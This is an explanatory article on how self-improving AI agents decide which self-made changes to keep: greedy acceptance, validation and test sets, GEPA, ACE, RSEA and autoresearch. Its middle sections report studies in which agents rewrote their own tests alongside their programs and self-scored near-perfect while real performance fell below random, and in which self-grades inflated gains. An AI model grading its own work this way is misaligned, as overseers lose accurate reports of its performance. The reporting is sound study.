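# How self-improving AI agents decide which changes to keep

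## How an agent changes itself and decides what to keep

A self-improving AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, then changes parts of itself based on how they went. It may add a note to its memory, save a procedure for later, reword its own instructions or edit its own code. Some of these changes help, some do nothing and some make the agent worse, so the agent needs a rule for choosing which to keep. The field is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them came out in 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

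In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, based on ratings by its own Claude models (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). On this rating scale, Claude "leads" work when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This means AI now proposes many of the changes to AI systems, and checking those changes has become a practical matter.

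### The model and its harness

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, and on its own it answers once and stops. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop. As *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes it, the model reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats this until it finishes or reaches a limit. The tool might run a command, open a file or search the web. The harness is everything around the model that shapes this process: the standing instructions (the prompt), the tools, the memory, the saved procedures, and the control code that sets when to retry and when to stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "scaffold" for the harness.

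Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn its input into its output, and changing them takes more training. An agent that rewrites its harness doesn't change the weights, but it can still improve because the model's behavior also depends on the text it is given and the tools it can use.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a task that required a data-extraction script. Under the original harness, the agent wrote the script, hit errors while trying to edit it, kept modifying the same file, then deleted it and stopped, so the grader found no script. The researchers' system then added a reminder to create the missing file, which appeared whenever a tool call failed. With that reminder, the same model wrote the script again, repaired it, checked its output and left it in place. Across three models and three benchmarks,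 each of the nine final harnesses passed more tasks than the one it started from. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where an agent operates several apps through their programming interfaces, and the model GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. The starting harnesses were deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Some failures can't be fixed by editing the harness. To identify them, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compare the model's reasoning with the agent's actions. If the reasoning identifies the right fix but the editing tool rejects its format, or the agent stops before it runs the tests, the harness is at fault. If the tools work properly and every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem, the model lacks the knowledge, and they would leave the harness unchanged. A new harness may also mainly change the cost of running the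 agent. *Finding the Right Fit* cites results in which the number of tokens (word fragments) per solved task differed up to 40-fold between harnesses, while the share of tasks solved changed only slightly.

### A second try and a lasting change

Ren and colleagues distinguish self-improvement, which changes the configuration that later tasks inherit, from changes to an agent's temporary state. The temporary state includes plans, recent messages and working notes, which the agent typically discards when the task ends. For example, an agent that runs its code, reads an error message and fixes the bug has done better on that task, but it has not improved itself in this sense because it starts the next task with the same configuration.

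A bad retry spoils only one task, but a bad lasting change can spoil every later task, and the agent will propose further changes from that worse starting point. A note on why an attempt failed is part of a retry if the agent uses it only for the next attempt at that task, but it becomes a lasting change once the agent consults it on other tasks.

### What a change looks like

The simplest change is a written reflection. After a failure, an agent might store this note: "The task asked for a file, and I only printed the answer. Check the required output path first." Reflexion, a system from 2023, uses notes like this.

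A skill is a procedure, in text or code, that the agent saves and reuses. One example, from Ren and colleagues, is a routine for collecting wood. In the game Minecraft, where the agent Voyager builds a library of skills, this could be a short function that finds the nearest tree, walks to it, breaks the trunk and repeats until the agent has enough logs. When the agent next needs wood, it calls the function instead of working out the steps again.

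A prompt edit changes an agent's standing instructions. One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, running on MiniMax M2.5, sometimes finished without producing the file the task required. Its opening instruction was originally to inspect the workspace and find the smallest part that needed editing. The new instruction was to identify the required output file, make a first version as early as possible, and improve it from there.

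A code edit changes the program around the model. The same agent tended to get stuck in long runs of tool calls. Its harness had a control for this, but it was off. The accepted edit turned it on and changed `max_total_tool_messages` from `None` to `50`. At that limit, the program inserts a warning that the agent seems stuck, with instructions to stop repeating the failed path, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. A prompt could have given much the same instructions, but with this edit the program counts the messages, so the model doesn't have to.

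### The loop, step by step

The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use. A candidate is a changed version that might replace it, and the proposer is the model or program that generates candidates.

1. Run the incumbent on a set of tasks and record what happens. An evaluator, here each benchmark's own checking program, marks every run as a pass or a fail.
2. Propose candidates. The system first groups the failures by cause, since two runs can both end in a timeout for different reasons and need different repairs. The proposer is the same frozen model in another role. It receives the groups of failures, a list of the parts of the harness that it may edit, records of successes worth preserving and a summary of earlier attempts, and it writes several candidates, each with one narrow change.
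3. Evaluate each candidate, both on the tasks behind the diagnosis and on further tasks whose records the proposer never saw. Each task gets two attempts, which lessens the effect of a single lucky run.
4. Accept or reject. The acceptance rule settles whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. In this system the number of passes must not fall on either group of tasks and must rise on at least one. A candidate that gains five passes on one group and loses one on the other therefore fails.
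5. Repeat from the new incumbent. If several candidates pass in the same round, the system merges their edits, and the merged harness gets its first score at the start of the next round.

Other systems vary these steps. Shah and Kathrotia describe loops in which a separate model proposes changes, which helps when the agent's own model is small, and loops that save accepted versions to an archive instead of replacing a single current version. Acceptance rules, which papers also call gates, commit rules or promotion rules, vary too. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition that a system keeps a change only if success does not fall on later tasks that played no part in forming it, so a tie is enough. The paper adds that many systems use a weaker check, such as whether the new code compiles.

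### Validation tasks, test tasks and false acceptance

A proposer that works from a failed task can write a change that fixes only that task. To guard against this, researchers have the acceptance rule score candidates on a validation set, which contains tasks the proposer did not learn from. A change that enters the agent without this check is an unvalidated change. When the rule repeatedly picks winners using the same validation tasks, their scores on those tasks are partly due to luck. Measuring the resulting agent fairly therefore requires a test set, which contains tasks that neither the proposer nor the acceptance rule ever uses.

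Papers use the term "held-out" for both validation and test sets, which can mislead. Zhang and colleagues use their held-out tasks in every round to decide which changes to accept, so these tasks form a validation set, and the gains on them are partly due to selection. This matters little for GLM-5 on AppWorld, where the pass rate on those tasks rose from 41.1% to 77.8%, but a good deal for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The rate there rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra pass across 33 tasks with two attempts at each.

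A false acceptance is an accepted change that doesn't improve the agent's true performance, meaning its success rate over all the tasks of the kind it might meet. It is harmful if true performance falls. Researchers can't measure true performance directly, so they estimate it on a test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used 40 validation tasks and a separate pool of 120, and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy on the 120 didn't rise and as harmful if it fell. Strict rules lead to the opposite error, rejecting a change that would have helped.

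Either error can start with the evaluator, because an acceptance rule based on its verdicts carries over its mistakes. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), an AI judge tested on only 20 tasks passed 10% of the runs it should have failed and failed 21% of the runs it should have passed.

### An example: 24 out of 40 against 26 out of 40

Suppose an agent solves 24 of 40 validation tasks with its current prompt, and 26 of the same 40 with a new prompt from its proposer. A program checks the answers, so the counts are right. Should the new prompt replace the old one?

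The success rate has gone from 60% to 65%, which would be a worthwhile gain if it were real. But the totals don't show which tasks each prompt solved. The new prompt may solve the same 24 tasks and two more, or it may solve nine that the old one failed and fail seven that the old one solved. Forty tasks is also a small sample. An agent that solves 60% of such tasks in the long run will average 24 out of 40, but its count on any one set of 40 will typically be about three above or below that, so the old prompt could easily have scored 26 on a different set.

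Suppose that on 120 fresh test tasks, the old prompt solves 72 and the new one 71. Accepting the new prompt was then a false acceptance by ZayxShawn's measure, and slightly harmful, though a gap of one task in 120 is well within chance. If the new prompt had solved 78, it would have matched the earlier 65%.

The decision is harder when the new prompt is one of many. Most of the rules that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares first pick the candidate with the best score, and differ in when they accept it. If ten prompts no better than the old one all run on the same 40 tasks, the highest score will probably be above 24 by luck alone.

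### Five views on how much evidence is enough

Researchers disagree about what a change like this one has to show before an agent keeps it.

- Some trust the agent's own judgement, on the ground that the agent has a full record of what went wrong and can tell which lessons are worth storing. It could adopt the new prompt because the wording answers a failure it has just met, without running the 40 tasks at all.
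- Others keep what scores higher, an approach that includes GEPA, a system that searches for better prompts. Since 26 beats 24, the new prompt becomes the incumbent, and a later round can replace it if it was a mistake.
- Designers of systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep many versions in an archive instead of a single incumbent. Both prompts can stay, and later changes can start from either.
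- The most demanding position is to require proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. A score of 26 out of 40 proves nothing of the kind, so the old prompt stays.
- Those who require statistical evidence accept a change only when its gain is larger than chance would readily produce. Two extra tasks out of 40 fall short of the usual thresholds, and the old prompt stays unless further tasks strengthen the case.

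## Accepting changes on the agent's own judgement

An agent that relies on its own judgement stores a lesson as soon as it has written it, without first running validation tasks. The agent's later work shows whether the lesson was sound.

Letting an agent judge its own changes is useful when there is no validation set to test them on. For much of an agent's ordinary work, nobody has collected the tasks or worked out the right answers that such a set requires. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet next. An agent that has just started using a new company's software has no such set, but it soon has failures to learn from.

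Validation also takes many tokens and a lot of time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Self-Harness, measured both on AppWorld in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They compared GEPA, which scores candidate prompts on validation tasks, with their own system, ACE, which stores lessons without validating them this way. GEPA used 204 million input tokens while learning, about two-thirds of them to run candidates on 57 validation tasks. ACE used 39 million in total. In a timed comparison, GEPA needed about 15 hours and ACE under three. ACE loses some of this saving later because its notes grow long, and at test time it used more than twice as many input tokens per task as GEPA. But much of that text repeats between calls, and in a test with GPT-5.1 the discount for repeated text cut the input bill by 83%.

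An agent that stores lessons immediately can also improve while people are using it, applying what it learned from a mistake on one request to the next. And a bad note seems easy to undo. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. Anyone can read a sentence in a file and delete it, though deleting it is harder once other skills depend on it.

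### What the agent checks before it stores

The best-known systems of this kind include a check, but it usually doesn't cover the lesson itself. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the agent into three roles. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a third model reads the record and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. This reflection goes into memory without being checked, and the actor reads it before trying again. The memory usually holds one to three reflections. The loop stops once an attempt passes the evaluator.

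The evaluator varied with the task. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the reference answer. In one version for ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, a simple rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote its own unit tests, which run the code on an input and compare the output with an expected value. It used at most six per problem, and a program screened them only for valid syntax.

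A Reflexion note mainly serves the next attempt at the same task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that draws lasting lessons from such attempts. The agent first practises on training tasks, retrying its failures as Reflexion does. A model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, or looks for patterns that several successes share, and updates a list of general insights by adding one, rewording one, or voting for or against one. A new insight starts with a count of two, gains one for each edit or upvote, loses one for each downvote, and is removed at zero. The count is meant to filter out wrong lessons, since even a successful attempt can contain poor moves. But the votes are only the model's opinion after reading more records. ExpeL doesn't test an insight by comparing the agent's performance with and without it.

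*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the Minecraft agent with the library of skills, stores programs instead of advice. GPT-4 picks a task, such as making a stone shovel, writes a function for it and runs the function in the game. GPT-4 then gets up to four rounds to repair the code, using error messages and reports from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the agent's state, including what it is carrying. If this copy judges the task done, the agent adds the function to its library and can retrieve it for later tasks.

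This is a stricter check than Reflexion's or ExpeL's, because the agent stores the same function that it ran. But it covers only the task the function was written for, in the agent's location at the time. GPT-4 is prompted to write generic, reusable functions, but the check doesn't test whether they are. For example, a function that makes a shovel when the agent already has sticks might fail when the agent has none.

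ACE corrects entries after storing them. One model attempts tasks, a second extracts lessons from the record of those attempts, and a third writes the lessons up as short entries. An ordinary program then merges the entries into a growing file, which Zhang and colleagues call a playbook, and removes near-duplicates. As the agent works, it marks entries as helpful or harmful, and each entry keeps a count of both. Nothing stops a bad entry from being added, and its removal depends on the agent noticing that it did harm.

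ACE's playbook grows by small entries, which limits how much damage one bad update can do. In an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites all its notes at every step. During one run on AppWorld, a single rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. When Zhang and colleagues switched off incremental updates in ACE, its average gain on AppWorld's normal tasks dropped from 17.0 points to 3.6.

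### What these systems achieved

Most of the original results come from models far weaker than today's, but they showed that unvalidated lessons can help. An agent using Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts at each. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

ExpeL provides cleaner evidence, since its agent got a single attempt at each test task and had learned only from other tasks. Its success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotPotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Part of the gain came from showing the agent records of similar past successes. With only the list of insights that the model had edited and voted on, the agent reached 36% and 50%, a gain of roughly 8 to 10 points. With a list that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes, it reached only 32% on HotPotQA.

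When Zhao and colleagues also fed Reflexion-style reflections into the step that writes insights, the HotPotQA result fell to 29%, almost back to its starting level. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims that misled the model writing the insights.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Removing the second GPT-4, which served as the checker, cut the number of items by 73%. The checker's verdict also determines when the agent moves on to a new task, so this drop doesn't only reflect the quality of the library. In a fresh world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 trials of four unfamiliar tasks. Without the library it still succeeded in 11 of the 12 but needed more rounds, so the stored skills mostly saved time. Wang and colleagues report that the checker sometimes erred, for example by failing to recognise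 spider string in the agent's inventory as proof that it had beaten a spider. An error like this rejects a good skill, and wrongly judging a task complete would add a bad skill to the library.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Reflexion's programming results include an early measurement of how often an agent accepts wrong solutions. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems like HumanEval, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 without Reflexion did about equally well on both sets, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain why Reflexion helped on HumanEval and hurt on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the agent wrote for itself. Solutions that passed all of these tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP.

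A false pass does more harm here than a false failure. When correct code fails a faulty test, the agent looks again and may realise that the test is wrong, but it submits incorrect code and stops if weak tests let that code pass. Still, having no tests was worse than having imperfect ones. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, while an agent that reflected without running any tests solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was right and kept editing it. With both tests and reflection, it solved 68%. Both agent results differ from GPT-4's by only four problems, so they are suggestive at most.

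In those experiments the agent wrote new tests for each problem. The danger is greater when an agent revises a program and its tests together over many rounds. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) studied this by having seven models improve programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both the program and the tests, and the new version replaced the old one with no outside check. The researchers measured true performance over 30 full games that the model never saw. These games also ran under altered conditions, such as sometimes repeating the previous move instead of making the new one.

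Running seven models on five games gave 35 valid runs. Every run ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5 finished with a self-score of 1.00 in every game, but its Pong program got the lowest possible score and its Seaquest program got zero. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored the minimum of −21.0, only slightly below random play's −20.7. Without Pong, nine of the remaining 28 programs were still worse than random.

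Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail. In the first, the model never finds a good program, but its own tests are too easy to expose the remaining faults. In the second, it finds a good program and later edits out what made it good, while the tests also change and continue to pass. One run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the video game Breakout failed in the second way. Its true score reached 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

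Both failures can happen without the model cheating. If it misunderstands how the game works, it can build the same mistake into the program and the tests. This may be why two rules for keeping the tests strict didn't help. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, but a model can write stricter tests for situations that hardly matter. The other required the tests to show the program beating a trivial baseline, which a program can do even after losing most of its skill. On Breakout, under each rule, four of six models had lower final scores than with no rule.

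The same paper includes a short piece of mathematics on what any such rule can achieve. Let α be the chance that the rule rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the agent's evidence turns out in the two cases. It is 0 if harmful and harmless changes produce the same test results equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same results. With a TV of 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 40%, however cleverly the agent reasons. The bound doesn't show that self-written tests are useless. If they separate good changes from bad ones well, TV is high and the bound allows both errors to be small. An outside check helps only to the extent that it separates them better.

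The size of a hidden audit's advantage over the agent's own tests is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Guo and colleagues compared three rules for accepting changes on Breakout, using four models and the same number of candidates under each rule. The final programs averaged 7.7 points with no gate, and 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the previous version after a rejection. The average rose to 15.4 with a hidden audit, which plays games the agent can't see and returns only "accept" or "reject". Most of the gain therefore came from having a gate and restoring the previous version after a rejection, even though the agent wrote the tests. The audit's lead was wider in the larger Breakout experiment (30.0 against 13.4 for Gemini-3-Flash, for example), but the rules didn't get the same number of candidates in that experiment.

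### A strong model grading its own work

A capable model might write better tests for an ordinary business task than for Atari programs, which are an unusual kind of work. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by having a model build an agent for a company, for example to handle airline bookings or to check supplier invoices against contracts. The model interviews a simulated customer, writes the agent, and then writes its own small benchmark. It tries to improve the agent and keeps a new version only if the score on this benchmark rises. The researchers then score the agent on a held-out test set.

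In 24 improvement steps by Claude Opus 4.8, the self-grade and the held-out score both changed 11 times, and in 10 of those they moved in the same direction, so the self-grade was informative. But in six other steps the self-grade rose while the held-out score stayed flat. Since the builder accepts a version only when the self-grade rises, it can have accepted at most 17 of the 24, and more than a third of those it accepted must have brought no held-out gain. The self-grade also exaggerated the gains, rising by an average of 16.9 points per build while the held-out score rose by 3.2. On the airline task, the self-grade rose by 37.4 points and the held-out score by 6.0.

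The 24 steps come from 13 of the model's 21 builds. Srivastava and colleagues left out the other eight because those agents got the top score on the builder's benchmark at the first attempt, so the self-grade had no room to rise. Across models, 86 of 132 builds ended up with a near-perfect score on their own tests. Many of these tests were tiny, with a median of 7.5 examples. They may also have missed some of the customer's requirements. Opus 4.8 drew out only 59% of these in its interviews, against 83% for human builders, and a builder is unlikely to write a test for a requirement it never asked about.

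Across 252 builds with three models, the researchers found no detectable difference between builds that used self-graded improvement and builds that didn't. The uncertainty is wide, however. For Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness, the estimated effect was a loss of 9.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 21.0 to a gain of 2.2.

### When the environment supplies the verdict

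Defenders of self-judgement can answer that these experiments withheld the feedback it depends on. The agent in Guo and colleagues' study had to guess at conditions it never saw, and the builder in AppSci-Bench had to create its own test. In many settings the agent can observe whether it succeeded, and then it only has to explain the result.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex improved a Breakout program over many versions. Codex added ball and paddle detectors and a way of predicting where the ball would land. It also built up video replays, experiment logs and regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. The score rose from 387 to 864, the maximum, according to besthub.dev's *Heuristic Learning*, a secondary account. By contrast, the best average among Guo and colleagues' unprotected Breakout runs was 19.1. The models, budgets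 and game settings differed, so the comparison can't show why Codex scored higher, but Codex did have detailed records of real play to work from.

ACE allows a closer comparison because it tested the same system on tasks with different kinds of feedback. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when the agent learned during use without being told the correct answers. The agent answered each task before learning from it.

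| Model | AppWorld | Formula | FiNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +17.1 | +11.0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.6 | +13.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | +11.6 | +6.0 | +1.7 |

In AppWorld, the agent's code either runs or raises an error. Formula asks for financial calculations. FiNER asks the agent to label items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and a wrong label produces no error message. All three models gained least on FiNER, and DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell. That model gained 7.6 points on FiNER when it learned from training examples with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without reliable feedback, the playbook can fill up with misleading entries. The AppWorld figures aren't fully comparable with one another, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had a warm-up on training tasks and GPT-5.1 ran only the normal tasks.

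With good feedback, ACE also improved accuracy when some of the lessons it stored were harmful. While the agent learned FiNER, the researchers instructed the model that extracts lessons to insert harmful ones at regular intervals. Accuracy was 76.1% when one update in five was harmful, compared with 78.3% when none were and 70.7% without ACE. It fell below the 70.7% baseline only when every update was harmful, dropping to 66.7%. This supports storing lessons freely when mistakes are scattered. It gives less support for doing so in the Atari runs, where one wrong assumption could affect every round.

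Self-judgement suits tasks where the agent gets feedback from a source it can't edit, gets it before storing a lesson, and can rely on that source to work the same way later. Crafting in Minecraft qualifies because the inventory shows whether the agent has made a shovel. Household chores in ALFWorld also qualify, since the game signals completion, as does programming against tests that someone else wrote. AppWorld qualifies only in part, because code can run without errors and still send the wrong email. Labelling documents without an answer key, designing slides and reviewing text for policy violations don't qualify, because no error message reveals a poor result. Games qualify if the agent practises under the conditions it will later face.

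Self-improving programs have long needed outside judgement of their changes. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, owed much of its success to its user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

An agent may not improve even when it gets a reliable verdict on its attempts. Reflexion brought no clear improvement on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the agent's reflections after failed purchases were unhelpful. On HumanEval, a weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of the problems with or without Reflexion.

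The verdict also applies to an attempt, while the agent stores a lesson drawn from it. In one of Reflexion's examples, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, left to look for a lamp elsewhere, and failed. It reflected that it should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second, and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The game's verdict was correct, and the note probably helped by recording where the lamp was. But the agent succeeded without following its advice about the order, and it would have learned nothing useful by storing that advice as a general rule. To find that out, someone would have to run the agent on other tasks with and without the rule.

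## Keeping a change when its score rises

To find out whether a lesson helps, a developer can run the agent with and without it on the same validation tasks and keep whichever version scores higher. Researchers call this the greedy rule. It accepts a candidate if

s(candidate) > s(incumbent),

where s is the share of validation tasks solved, so the prompt that solved 26 of the 40 tasks replaces the one that solved 24. ZayxShawn calls the rule near-universal among self-evolving agents, though some systems add safeguards such as a second validation set.

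### The case for the rule

The greedy rule takes one line of code and doesn't require choosing a significance level or working out a sample size. If a candidate is as likely to be better as worse before testing, and switching has no drawbacks, the higher score is the best available guide to which version to use. Waiting for stronger evidence would mean running the version that is probably worse in the meantime.

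The greedy rule also often keeps small gains. Suppose the new prompt really is five points better. The two prompts get different results on 10 of the 40 tasks, and the new one has a 60% chance of winning each of those. The greedy rule accepts it if it wins at least six, which happens 63% of the time. A rule that accepts at most 5% of useless changes would require at least nine wins and would accept this prompt only about 5% of the time.

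ZayxShawn reports a milder version of this trade-off. A small model doing school arithmetic started with an instruction that discouraged it from reasoning, and removing the instruction raised its score by about 18 points. Agents that used the greedy rule gained 18 points but also accepted some useless and harmful changes, while agents that used ZayxShawn's statistical test gained 14.

When a score is exact, the greedy rule makes no statistical error. For example, counting a circuit's gates gives the same number every time, so a circuit with 44 gates is always smaller than one with 45.

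### Autoresearch: five minutes per change

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies the greedy rule to training a small language model. A coding agent edits the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its score. If the score has improved, the agent saves the edit in the project's version history and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous script.

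The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. Garry's List, a site that reproduces Karpathy's announcement, points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare very different designs. But the fixed training time favours changes that improve the score within five minutes over changes that would help more in a longer run.

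A chart in the announcement shows 83 experiments, and the agent kept the changes from 15 of them. Fortune (2026) describes a longer run in which the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training sped up by 11%. This speedup is better evidence for the changes than the scores used to select them, because it was measured on a different model. But it reflects the combined effect of all 20 changes, so some of them may contribute nothing.

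Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to speed up other software. The agent ran the project's test suite as well as a speed benchmark, so it could notice when faster code gave wrong results. The programmer Simon Willison counted 93 saved changes from around 120 experiments. One change, a quicker way of searching text, cut parsing time by about 12%.

### GEPA: a small check, then a larger one

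GEPA, the prompt-search system, avoids some of the cost of validation with a cheap first check. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that starts from a pool containing only the original prompt:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training tasks. GEPA records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
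2. Reflect. A model reads these records alongside the current prompt, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
4. Add a prompt that passes to the pool, and score it on every validation task.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks.

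The greedy rule operates in steps 3 and 5. Step 3 is a weak check because it uses only three tasks, and the model that wrote the new prompt has just read about them. The check is meant to save money: on HotpotQA, which has 300 validation tasks, it lets GEPA discard a poor prompt without paying for 300 more runs. Accepting a useless prompt at this step also does fairly little harm, because the prompt joins the pool without displacing any other.

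A prompt can change substantially. One prompt for HotpotQA began as a single line instructing the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA's version tells the model to search for the missing information instead of rewording the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

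With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average test score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, and the HotpotQA score from 38 to 69. Because these are test scores, luck on the validation tasks can't explain the gains. But a high validation score didn't guarantee a high test score. On IFBench, where the test tasks contain kinds of instruction that are absent from the validation tasks, Qwen3 8B scored 36.9 with the original prompt and 28.2 with a variant of GEPA that merges prompts.

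In step 1, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on each validation task. It removes any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task, then draws at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A prompt that solves only 22 of 40 tasks can therefore stay in use if it solves two that no other prompt can, even when other prompts have higher average scores.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's method with always editing the top-scoring version, using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the greedy rule. In one example they show, the greedy rule found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. So it can lose good changes even when every score is accurate, because a version with a lower average may be the better starting point for the next edit.

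### RSEA: letting ties through, but only so far

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) argue that checking changes matters more than the method used to write them. Their agent, RSEA, keeps notes made up of a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of step-by-step procedures. In each round, it attempts some practice tasks and rewrites all three parts based on the results. The system then scores the new notes on separate validation tasks.

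RSEA keeps two versions of its notes: a working version, from which the next rewrite starts, and a best version, which the agent finally uses. A rewrite replaces the working version if it scores at least as well, but replaces the best version only if it beats the highest score so far. Accepting ties for the working version lets the search move on when scores stop rising. The best version starts out empty, and an agent with empty notes is a plain ReAct agent, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting. If no rewrite beats the plain agent, RSEA returns it.

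| Benchmark | Tasks | Test size | ReAct | RSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 134 tasks, 5 runs | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and tools | 30 tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| τ-bench | Customer service for a shop | 60 tasks | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| WebShop | Buying products online | 100 tasks | 0.429 | 0.437 |

Only the ALFWorld gain is larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.015), and even there the average varied a good deal between runs, with a 95% interval of ±9.3 points. Much of the gain came from tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, where success rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Nguyen and colleagues credit a skill with the instruction to use the desk lamp before examining anything.

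The losses on GAIA and τ-bench are one task each. On WebShop, every candidate did worse than the plain agent on the validation tasks, so RSEA returned the plain agent. The small difference in the table is therefore between two runs of the same design.

Nguyen and colleagues call the method "monotone-safe" because it never did significantly worse than ReAct. But with 30 or 60 test tasks, only a large loss would count as significant. The guarantee covers only the validation tasks. On τ-bench, the best version's validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but RSEA solved 24 of the test tasks and ReAct solved 25.

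The best evidence for checking changes on a validation set is the performance of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes without this check. It scored 70.7% on ALFWorld but only 0.136 on WebShop, less than a third of ReAct's score. A validation set would very probably have exposed a loss that large. But Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful attempts, also without validation, beat ReAct on all three benchmarks where the researchers ran it.

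RSEA was also run on ALFWorld without separate validation tasks, choosing notes by their score on the practice tasks. The chosen notes scored 100% on the practice tasks but 66.7% on the test tasks, so the practice score was a badly misleading forecast. The notes themselves were almost as good as those chosen with separate validation tasks, which scored 67.3% on the test tasks.

### How often luck is enough

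Take the two prompts again, with 24 and 26 correct answers out of 40, and suppose they get different results on 10 tasks. The new prompt must have won six of these and lost four. If neither prompt is better, each of the 10 is like the toss of a fair coin. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 252 of them are ties at five each. The new prompt comes out ahead in half of the rest:

(1,024 − 252) / 2 = 386, and 386/1,024 ≈ 38%.

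So a useless change has a 38% chance of being accepted. If the proposer offers 30 such changes, one per round, and each round uses fresh tasks, the greedy rule will accept about 11 of them. A rule that also accepts ties would let through 62%, or about 19 of the 30. RSEA uses such a rule for its working version, so it needs the stricter one for the version it returns.

A larger validation set raises the 38% chance of accepting a useless change. If the prompts differ on 100 tasks instead of 10, ties are rarer and the chance rises to 46%. The extra tasks do help reject harmful changes. A candidate that wins only 40% of the tasks where the two prompts differ has a 17% chance of acceptance with 10 such tasks, and less than 2% with 100. With enough tasks, most false acceptances are therefore changes that make almost no difference, though they still add text to the prompt and code to maintain.

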